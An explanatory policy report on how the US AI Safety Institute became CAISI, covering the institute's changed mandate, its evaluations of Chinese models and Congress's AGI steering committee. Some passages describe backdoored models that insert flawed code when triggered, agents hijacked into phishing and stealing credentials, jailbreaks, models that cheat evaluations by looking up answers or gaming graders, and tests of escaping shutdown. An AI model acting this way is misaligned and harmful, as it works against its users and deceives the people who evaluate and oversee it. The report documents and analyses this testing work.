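The closest Vance came to a forecast was his claim that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. He made a similar argument in March in his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025). This claim fits poorly with a belief that AGI is near. Vance may have doubted that such systems would arrive soon, but he may also have thought that people would still have work after they did, or have wanted to reassure voters. His remark is modest evidence of skepticism about AGI,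 but it does little to explain why the administration opposed safety rules. In Paris he based that opposition on competition and innovation, and both arguments would still apply if AGI were two years away.

### Buchanan's reply about railroads

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, answered Vance in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, rejecting the idea that a country must choose between safety and opportunity. Early American railroads had so many accidents, he argued, that people were reluctant to use them. Block signals then kept trains from entering the same stretch of track at the same time, air brakes stopped them more reliably, and standard track widths let them run on different companies' lines. These changes were not always popular, but they made railroads faster and more widely used. Jake Sullivan had made a shorter version of the argument when he presented NSM-25.

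Like Kelly's argument that companies had commercial reasons to cooperate on safety, the comparison is weaker for failures that customers don't notice the way passengers notice crashes.

Railroad history also supports stronger rules than Biden's. Congress required air brakes in 1893 because many railroads had been slow to install them, whereas the institute could not require developers to fix anything.

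Trump's earlier policy was closer to Buchanan's view than to Vance's. Shaw notes that Trump's 2019 executive order on AI treated safety and security concerns as possible barriers to wider use. It directed NIST to plan how the government could support standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, still listed the order among the sources of current federal duties. Trump had thus accepted for years that safety work could help people adopt AI, but by 2025 his administration was putting much more weight on that work's possible drawbacks.

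### Departures and cuts at the institute

Elizabeth Kelly announced on February 5 that she was stepping down as the institute's director. Two days later, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three sources, that none of the institute's technical staff would go to Paris. The delegation included staff from the White House science office instead.

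The institute had been set up partly to work with foreign testers, and Kelly had hosted the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The institute's absence from Paris suggests that the White House did not want testing to be a large part of its message there, but doesn't show that it wanted testing to end. The summit also came only three weeks after the inauguration, so it is a poor guide to settled policy.

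Later in February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, and the press expected the institute to be among the offices hit hardest. Probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a federal job, are easier to dismiss. In early March NIST dismissed about 70 of them. The published figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many people the institute lost.

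The dismissals were part of a drive to shrink the entire federal workforce. The institute was especially exposed because it had begun hiring only in 2024 and most of its staff were recent hires, so it could have suffered badly even if nobody in the White House had considered it. Trump's advisers could have asked for an exemption if they had urgently wanted federal testing. Their failure to protect the institute suggests that they gave it low priority, which could reflect their view of the danger, their view of the institute or the confusion of those weeks.

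### New instructions for partner researchers

The institute's new instructions to its outside partners are better evidence because they were specifically about AI. Wired reported in March that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of the institute's consortium of outside advisers. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with references to tools for labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. It also asked members to prioritize reducing ideological bias, to enable "human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

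That phrase closely follows the January 23 order, which listed both as goals of American AI dominance. The Republican platform of July 2024 had also promised AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. So at least some of NIST's new language came from a political program Republicans wrote before the election.

Testing work continued under the agreement, which called for one group to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI. An administration that thought frontier models were harmless might have closed that group. NIST kept it and gave the tests a different purpose, and Commerce followed the same pattern when it renamed the institute in June. But removing "AI safety" from the list of skills could have discouraged researchers who worked on loss of control from taking part.

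### Whether doubts about takeoff came first

The timing rules out one version of the belief explanation. Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal the Biden order, so nothing that happened in AI in 2025 can explain the promise. The first big surprise of 2025 came only on the day Trump revoked the order, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled the best American ones at reasoning.

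But Trump's team might already have doubted in 2024 that a takeoff was coming. If so, they would have needed no new evidence, and their early promise would fit the belief explanation just as well. Such doubts were common at the time, and Vance's remarks about jobs are easier to understand if he shared some of them.

The main problem with this counterclaim is that the case for the Biden order did not depend on a takeoff. The dangers it named could arise even with slow progress, so someone who thought a takeoff was impossible could still have wanted the reports. To explain the repeal, skeptics would also have to doubt these nearer dangers or believe that the reports were burdensome. The platform's complaint about innovation was an objection to the order's burden.

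The administration's other decisions suggest that it expected AI to keep growing in importance. Neither the January list nor the March one revoked Biden's order of January 14, 2025, on building AI data centers. On January 21 Trump announced Stargate, a private project to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. In April the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites that companies might use for data centers, and dropped Biden's emphasis on clean energy, as Geltzer noted on the Just Security podcast. However, these decisions do not show that anyone expected a takeoff, since ordinary growth would also justify data centers.

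The evidence from these months therefore suggests that Trump revoked the order because of his administration's priorities. It does not show what his advisers privately thought about takeoff, because they could have made the same decision with or without doubts about it. The counterclaim would be much stronger if one of them had argued before the inauguration that the order was unnecessary because progress would be slow. That argument does not appear in the platform, or later in the January orders or Vance's speech.

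## June 2025: the institute is renamed and its mandate rewritten

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out six tasks for the center. Most continued the institute's testing work, but the statement omitted system autonomy and the automated development of dangerous models, the two risks in the old mandate closest to a takeoff. This omission is more informative than Trump's revocation of the whole Biden order in January, because Lutnick's staff chose which risks to list.

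### How the name lost the word "safety"

Lutnick had already emphasized standards in written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. When a senator asked whether he would support NIST's work on testing AI for "reliability and safety", he replied that NIST should ensure American leadership on AI standards. He did not mention safety, though he promised to work with senators on legislation.

Supporters of NIST tried to persuade him that its AI work suited Trump's agenda. In a March 10 letter, a group of organizations reminded him that the work had begun in Trump's first term and had helped American companies lead the world (i2Coalition, *Advancing American AI Leadership*, 2025).

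Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29 that officials planned to adopt that name within days. One of its two anonymous sources had seen an early draft of the press release. The draft gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. If the report was accurate, officials replaced "Safety and Leadership" with "Standards and Innovation" in the last few days, after drafting much of the mandate.

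On the evening of the announcement, Lutnick told an AI industry gala that the center would be a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The network, which hosted the gala, wrote that Trump was "closing" the institute. That was misleading, since a week later NIST (2025) told its outside advisers that the center would continue to operate within NIST.

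The Commerce Department did not immediately answer questions from CIO Dive, a trade publication, about how the old and new bodies differed, but comparing their mandates shows some of the differences.

### The two mandates compared

Section 3.3 of Biden's national security memorandum contained the institute's testing duties. The table sets them beside Lutnick's six tasks.

| Subject | Memorandum, section 3.3 (October 2024) | Lutnick's statement (June 2025) | Change |
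|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Government's primary contact for testing | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Basis for testing | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators | Kept |
| Unclassified tests | Lead them | Lead them | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Named | Kept |
| Other agencies | Share results and plan classified tests | Develop methods and carry out tests together | Kept |
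| Guidance for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness, including harassment and impersonation | Security | Narrowed |
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Not specified | No longer named |
| System autonomy | Named | Absent | No longer named |
| Automated development of dangerous models | Named | Absent | No longer named |
| Civil rights, privacy and discrimination | Included "as appropriate" | Absent | No longer named |
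| Serious threats to public safety | Warn the developer and recommend remedies | Absent | No longer named |
| Deadlines and reports to the president | Several deadlines; a report at least once a year | Absent | No longer named |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Absent | Look for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International competition | Absent | Compare American and rival systems and track the use of foreign ones | Added |
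| Foreign regulation | Absent | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology | Added |
| International standards | Absent | Help ensure American dominance | Added |

Some of these differences may mean little. Section 3.3 takes up about five pages of the government's official text on govinfo, while Lutnick's tasks fit on one page of a press statement. His staff could have left out deadlines and reports to keep the statement short.

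The memorandum lists "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". Lutnick's statement lists only the first three, in the same order. His staff probably worked from the older list or a text based on it, and someone decided to cut system autonomy. Length does not explain the cut, since keeping the item would have added only two words.

Biden's memorandum was still in force, so the omission did not cancel the old duty. But Lutnick announced the changes "under the direction of President Trump", so the center's staff had good reason to follow the new list.

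The new mandate was broader in some ways. It referred to "commercial AI systems", a category that includes products much less capable than frontier models, and it covered foreign models. The center could test many foreign models without anyone's agreement because their developers publish the weights.

Lutnick asked the center to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden feature that someone can trigger later. For example, a model might write secure code for most users but insert a flaw whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The center therefore still had to consider whether an AI system might secretly act against its users, but the mandate named this danger only for adversaries' systems, even though an American model could develop similar behavior by accident in training.

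The center's international role changed the most. Elizabeth Kelly had wanted foreign institutes to share methods and test models together, but Lutnick told the center to represent American interests against foreign rules. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified this as a new focus. The center nevertheless continued its technical cooperation with Britain, which had by then renamed its own body the AI Security Institute.

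### What "demonstrable risks" could mean

Lutnick wrote that the center's evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable".

The mandate may set a standard of evidence, under which the center should concentrate on dangers that testers can show in an experiment. The harm need not have happened yet. Biosecurity is on the list even though the institute's published tests had measured only laboratory skills that a weapon maker might need.

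Lutnick's testimony to a Senate committee the next day somewhat supports this interpretation. Senator Susan Collins described a court ruling against federal fisheries officials, who had relied on worst-case modeling that the judges thought was "very likely wrong". Lutnick agreed that such decisions should rest on "only real science, not opinion-based science", according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. He was talking about Maine's lobster industry, not AI, but the exchange suggests that he distrusted rules based on worst-case projections, which would include many warnings about takeoff.

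A requirement that risks be testable would not explain why the new mandate leaves out system autonomy and automated development, though, because the American and British tests of late 2024 had already measured parts of both.

Lutnick did not apply such a standard consistently either. In the sentence before the one about demonstrable risks, he told the center to evaluate capabilities that "may pose risks" to national security. He treated suspicion as enough reason to examine adversaries' systems, asking the center to look into "potential" vulnerabilities and even "the possibility of backdoors".

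Lutnick may instead have wanted to exclude dangers that had not yet appeared. Biden's memorandum covered "current and near-future AI systems". Its passage on AI progress, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), acknowledged that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but the memorandum still directed agencies to prepare for more powerful systems. Lutnick twice called AI systems "rapidly developing" but did not ask the center to prepare for new dangers this development might bring. An official who doubted a takeoff might write such a mandate, but so might one who thought the center should deal with present dangers first and add others later.

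The word was also a political signal. Lutnick complained in the same statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute he was renaming had no power to censor or regulate anyone. "Demonstrable" implied that Biden's officials had worried about imaginary risks, but Lutnick named no such risks.

The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" in *From safety to secure innovation*, because Lutnick promised both that national security standards would no longer limit innovators and that the center would keep AI systems secure to those standards. The contradiction makes more sense if Lutnick was addressing both companies that disliked regulation and officials who wanted testing to continue.

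Whatever Lutnick intended, "such as" introduces examples, so his list is open, and "focus" sets a priority without forbidding other work. The center's staff could still test for autonomy if they persuaded their superiors that the risk was demonstrable, but Biden's requirement to run these tests was gone.

That difference matters more when money is short. Trump's proposed 2026 budget would have cut NIST's funding by $325 million, according to Senator Jerry Moran, who chaired Lutnick's hearing. That was more than a fifth of the agency's 2024 budget. The proposal maintained funding for AI research, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Still, a small office with an uncertain budget is likely to postpone tests that its secretary has not asked for.

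### Why a fast takeoff is hard to demonstrate in advance

Testers can show that a model is able to hack by giving it an isolated computer to break into. They cannot demonstrate a takeoff this way, because a complete demonstration would itself be a takeoff, with a series of models each helping to build the next using a large company's computing power. Beforehand, testers can measure only the parts, such as how well one model does AI research tasks or how much it speeds up a company's engineers.

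Early measurements may also look similar whether or not a takeoff is coming. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation of models makes AI research 5 percent faster. Each later generation might add another 5 percentage points in a slow case, or triple the gain in a fast one.

| Generation | Gain in research speed, slow case | Gain in research speed, fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
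| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 135% |
| 5 | 25% | 405% |

If measurements can be wrong by 10 points in either direction, nobody could reliably tell the two cases apart until the third generation. If each generation also requires work that would take people 12 months without AI, then in the fast case the fourth generation would arrive about 8.3 months (12 ÷ 1.45) after the third, and the fifth about 5.1 months (12 ÷ 2.35) after that. Research would then be running at five times its original speed, just over 13 months after the first clear evidence.

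Officials who waited for that evidence would have those 13 months to confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out. Even then they could not be sure the trend would continue.

In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI similarly distinguished a takeoff from its early signs, writing that the existing acceleration in AI research was "not recursive self-improvement" but was evidence of where things were heading, and that governments should develop common ways of measuring it. Tests of whether models can automate AI development would be one such measure. Lutnick no longer named these tests, which are the most demonstrable part of the case for a takeoff.

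Lutnick's wording can reasonably be defended as a limit on officials, who could justify almost any restriction on AI if they could act on any danger that nobody can rule out. But the center only ran voluntary tests, and requiring evidence of a danger makes less sense before a test that might supply it than before a restriction on a company.

### A new label, a narrower job or a different purpose

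Several observers thought little had changed apart from the name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the center's main role appeared to be "more or less the same" and noted that Trump had also kept several other Biden policies. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

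The first five rows of the table support this view. But Carson's group was lobbying Congress to fund the center, so it had a reason to emphasize bipartisan agreement. It also said that NIST had begun evaluating frontier AI under Trump's first administration. That exaggerates NIST's early role. NIST worked on AI in those years, but the government did not create a body to test frontier models until 2023.

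Industry groups were pleased too. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and asked that the center and NIST get enough resources, CIO Dive reported. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance looked forward to working with the center and learning more about its work.

Others thought the change narrowed the institute's mandate. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that security deals with technical weaknesses that testers can measure, but is "potentially narrow". Safety, as they used the word, also includes long-term risks and possible catastrophes caused by new models. They asked what would happen to the safety work the institute had been set up to do.

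This judgment was harsher than Carvão's own a month earlier. On June 4 he had found the emphasis on standards reassuring and noted that the center kept some of the institute's main objectives, though he doubted that security alone would be enough. He wanted Congress to put the center into law, fund it permanently and define its mission after hearing from a wider range of people. Lutnick's list of tasks had not changed in the meantime, so the judgment was harsher because Carvão gave more weight to what the list left out.

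Carvão and his co-authors thought the new mandate reflected the wishes of companies that feared regulation. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to make the institute a single "front door" to the federal government that would coordinate expertise on national security and economic competitiveness. Carvão and his co-authors interpreted this as a request for "speed over scrutiny". But Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the companies' main contact for testing, and a single point of contact can make scrutiny easier as well as help companies avoid it.

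They also analyzed 10,068 public comments on Trump's planned AI Action Plan. About 41 percent of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development with fewer rules, while nearly 94 percent of those from civil society groups focused on safety, responsible AI and the public interest. These figures are better evidence that the two groups wanted different things than of what the general public wanted, because people who write to the government about AI are not a representative sample. The figures also do not show whose comments influenced Lutnick.

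The Center for AI Policy had made a related objection when Britain renamed its institute. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, it compared looking only at misuse to ignoring whether an airplane is safe and worrying only about the pilot. It did not object to the word "security", as long as the American institute kept working on dangers from the technology as well as from its users. Lutnick's mandate did not meet this condition, at least for American systems, since all three risks he listed most naturally concern people using AI to do harm.

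The narrowing had partly begun under Biden, however. The institute's draft guidance of January 2025 covered only deliberate misuse. Its tests had covered more than its guidance did, and Lutnick shortened the list of risks to test.

The change can also be seen as a shift from public safety to national security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) called it a pivot "toward national security and deregulation". The word "safety" does not appear in the six tasks. Lutnick dropped the duties that most directly protected ordinary people, such as looking for discrimination and advising developers on harassment, and added duties that would help the United States compete with rivals.

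This interpretation fits the table best. The new mandate drops civil rights and adds foreign regulation, which a mere change of name would not explain. It also keeps testing for biological and chemical weapons, which Lutnick could have stopped if he had cared only about deregulation. The difference from Biden is one of degree, since Biden had also issued the institute's mandate as a national security document and told it to look for capabilities that might threaten national security.

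But a focus on national security does not explain why Lutnick left out system autonomy. A model that can attack computers without human direction, or build other models that can, is an obvious security problem, and the memorandum treated it as one. Lutnick's staff may have doubted that such dangers were realistic. They may also have associated the term "system autonomy" with the "AI safety" movement and avoided it for the same reason they changed the institute's name.

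The explanation that the administration doubted a takeoff therefore has more support here than in Trump's January orders. Naming one more risk would have taken almost no effort, so a government that thought a fast takeoff even modestly probable had little practical reason to leave it out. The political downside of the term is harder to estimate. Axios reported that "Safety" was still in the planned name on May 29, which suggests that the administration had not yet ruled out such language and makes the political explanation a little weaker. But Lutnick gave no forecast of AI progress, and nobody has publicly explained who removed the phrase or why.

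The omission could matter whatever the motive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warned that the center had too little money and authority to deal with the most advanced threats, including loss of human control. It called the timelines for dangerous capabilities uncertain and proposed a stronger body that would be useful whether those capabilities arrived early or late.

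### What happened to the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

NIST originally said that tests under the August 2024 agreements would build on the Biden order. The agreements were voluntary and outlasted the order, although Commerce later rewrote them.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described a partnership more than a year old that had recently expanded. The center was evaluating OpenAI's models for hacking, chemical and biological skills, and other abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported that the company's cooperation had grown from consultations into continuing access to its systems at various stages of development. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented the same work as a way to protect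 American innovation from security risks.

Commerce disclosed the new terms only in May 2026, when it announced agreements with three more developers. It had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither source dates the renegotiation, but Commerce probably completed it after Trump published the plan in July 2025.

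By then the wider system looked "awfully similar" to Biden's, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. OpenAI went further in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describing the center as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". The company was then urging Congress to put the federal government in charge of testing frontier models, so it had an interest in presenting the center as bipartisan.

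The 2024 agreements provided for research on "safety risks" and ways to reduce them. The 2025 and 2026 announcements do not show whether the revised versions kept that wording or cover system autonomy.

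## July to December 2025: the AI Action Plan and what the renamed center tested

On July 23, 2025, Trump's advisers published the action plan he had ordered in January. They gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) more work, including testing American frontier models for dangers to national security. In the following months, the center published two detailed evaluations, both of Chinese models, while its work on American models continued mostly in private. Meanwhile, Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, and Trump ordered a large program to speed up science with AI.

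### Frontier risks in the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the names of Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. It lists recommendations to federal agencies, mostly about deregulation, data centers, electricity and exports. About a page deals with dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The advisers wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". They named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and put the center in charge of testing for these risks with developers and other agencies.

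This list is longer than the one in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June mandate, but it too leaves out system autonomy and the automated development of dangerous models. The White House repeated Commerce's omission seven weeks later, so the June omission is a little less likely to have been an accident. The repetition is not fully independent evidence, because the plan's paragraph on foreign AI closely follows Lutnick's wording and its list may be based on the June one.

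The plan also went further than the mandate in the risks it covered. Lutnick had told the center to focus on "demonstrable" risks, but the plan's introduction calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks" as well.

The advisers also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so its behavior is hard to predict. They recommended a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits its operators set) and robustness against deliberate attacks. Researchers who fear losing control of AI work on the same problems, but the advisers' stated reason was that the military cannot easily use unpredictable systems where lives are at stake, which would be true even if AI never improved further.

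The plan's strictest safety measure concerned biology. A person who used AI to design a dangerous pathogen might still need to order custom genetic material from a supplier, so the advisers wanted every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. They asked for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, and a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious buyers. Because these rules would apply to laboratories and suppliers, not AI developers, they would work equally well against someone using a Chinese model whose developer had no agreement with the center.

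The plan gives the center a part in more than a dozen actions, including writing security standards for data centers and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier projects. It also asks agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but it could not fund their salaries. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on frontier risks but noted that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

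### How fast the plan's authors expected AI to advance

The Action Plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence or AI automating AI research. Biden's memorandum did not mention AGI either, but it ordered a test of whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. Unlike the plan, the memorandum also gave reasons to expect continued progress. The Action Plan predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", without estimating how long any would take.

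Several passages in the AI Action Plan suggest that AI's effects would spread gradually. The plan said the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was its slow adoption by large organizations, especially in fields such as health care. It also said AI would complement people's work without replacing it, repeating Vice President JD Vance's claim in Paris. Yet it asked the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs and to retrain people who lost work to AI, so it evidently did not treat that claim as certain.

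Slow adoption is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it may seem. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly, so it would not depend on adoption by hospitals. The plan's section on science comes closer to an argument against takeoff. It warns that AI's predictions are of little use to scientists who cannot also run more experiments. A similar limit might slow AI research, where experiments compete for scarce chips, but the section is about fields such as chemistry and biology and does not apply the point to AI itself.

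The AI Action Plan predicted that dangers in American frontier models would be "a preview" of what adversaries would have in the near future. The prediction implies that no country would pull permanently ahead, because American models would then show little about what rivals could soon do. Biden's memorandum rested on much the same assumption, treating the American lead as something the country could lose.

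Later evidence supports it. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

### How the center tested DeepSeek

The plan directed the center to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also repeated Lutnick's instructions to compare American and rival systems and to look for backdoors. The center published its first major response on September 30. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal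 agencies.

The main findings were as follows:

- Performance: the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.
- Cost: one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Hijacking: agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
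- Jailbreaking: with a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
- Propaganda: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking tests took place in a simulated environment, where the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This vulnerability is a serious problem for a company that wants to build products on DeepSeek's models. But it is not evidence that DeepSeek designed its models to act against their users, because a criminal gang could exploit it as easily as the Chinese government could.

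Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But according to MeriTalk, the center's staff called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in their methods and wrote that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other.

### The Kimi evaluation and the comparison with open models

In November the center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published on December 12, called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but behind the leading American ones. The evaluation also gives scores for most of the models in the DeepSeek study. The table shows results in percent for six of the eight tests. Like the Chinese models, gpt-oss is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

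| Test | Best American model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Hacking competitions | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Fixing software bugs | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Advanced science questions | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics (SMT) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

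The size of the American lead depends on the comparison. GPT-5 solved almost twice as many of the hacking competition tasks as DeepSeek's V3.1. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an American model that companies can also run on their own computers, on six of the eight tests, losing only the two that involved hacking. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek trailed "far behind" therefore fits only the comparison with the best American models. Kimi even did slightly better than GPT-5 on one mathematics test.

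The center also found that Kimi's answers agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. In the month after its release, Kimi had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in its first month. A capable model may not spread widely, so download counts give officials information that test scores do not.

All of this would help a government compete with China at almost any speed of AI progress. Tests of whether Chinese models could do AI research would be more useful for judging how close a rival was to a takeoff. The institute had given American models tasks of this kind in late 2024, but the Kimi evaluation covers only hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Software engineering is part of AI research, but fixing a known bug is much easier than choosing and running a research project.

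### Criticism of the DeepSeek evaluation

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the September report a "political hit piece". Hartford develops models without the usual safeguards and strongly supports open-source AI. He mainly objected that the report presented DeepSeek as a security threat without evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. He distinguished between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends a user's text to China, and downloading the weights, which lets a company keep its data on its own computers. He argued that the center blurred this distinction by counting downloads as a sign of growing risk.

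The distinction matters for privacy, but it does not affect the finding on hijacking, because an agent running on a company's own computers can still read a malicious email and follow its instructions.

Hartford also complained that the center had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open. His objection that outsiders cannot check private benchmarks was stronger. Evaluators keep some tests private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Readers therefore have to trust the center, which is harder when the secretary in charge is using the results to promote American products.

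He suggested that DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training, and asked how earlier American models would have done. In the institute's own tests, known jailbreaks had usually worked on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, which partly answers his question. The methods differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that DeepSeek's models had a weakness also found in a leading American model a year earlier.

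### Continued work with American companies

The center kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic throughout these months. In July it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the center's staff early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

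This was a practical success that also marked a change in the center's work. The 2024 tests had mostly measured what a model could help people do, while this one checked whether a commercial product was secure against attackers, which directly helped its maker. OpenAI confirmed that tests of dangerous capabilities continued, but it described its detailed work on biological safeguards during 2025 as a partnership with Britain's institute.

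NIST announced in September that Trump had used the Action Plan to assign the center to help developers protect themselves. NIST acknowledged in the same notice that the center had been doing this for a year, so in this case the plan provided a new justification for work that began under Biden.

### What share of the published work concerned foreign models

The center published two detailed model evaluations between July and December 2025, both of Chinese systems, whereas the two it published in late 2024 were of American ones. NIST's list of the center's news includes no full report on a new American model after the o1 test of December 2024, though the list is incomplete.

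The center's other publications included the September notice about OpenAI and Anthropic and a post on models that cheat in tests. Counting these with the two evaluations lowers the share of items mainly about foreign models to two of four. Counting the general posts on measurement in NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* would lower it further.

NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* is also relevant to system autonomy. It reports that some American models looked up answers online or satisfied an automatic grader without doing the task. Nobody had told the models to cheat, and successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. The center treated it mainly as a source of misleading scores, but it is also a mild example of AI taking unsanctioned action. Staff were therefore still studying such behavior after it was no longer listed in Lutnick's mandate.

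The center's published work is a poor guide to how it divided its time. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST figures in The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Most of these must have been unpublished, and many may have been of American models. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) still described the center as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

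The clearest practical change was therefore in what the public could see. In 2024 outsiders could read test results showing how well an American model improved other models or carried out tasks meant to resemble escaping shutdown. By late 2025 they could read far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but could not tell whether the center still ran the earlier kinds of tests on American ones. Companies might have wanted this secrecy as much as the government did, since an unflattering report could put off customers.

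The center's priorities had also changed. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Testing models for dangerous capabilities could fall under some of these, but it was no longer a separate focus area.

### Congress tells the Pentagon to plan for AGI

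The Action Plan avoided the term AGI, but Congress put it into law. On July 31, 2025, Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress included a version of the committee in its annual defense act, which Trump signed on December 18. Lawmakers renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI in its instructions.

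Under the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The defense secretary had until April 1, 2026, to set it up. Its members must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. They must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether adversaries are pursuing it, how to defend against its use and how people could override such systems.

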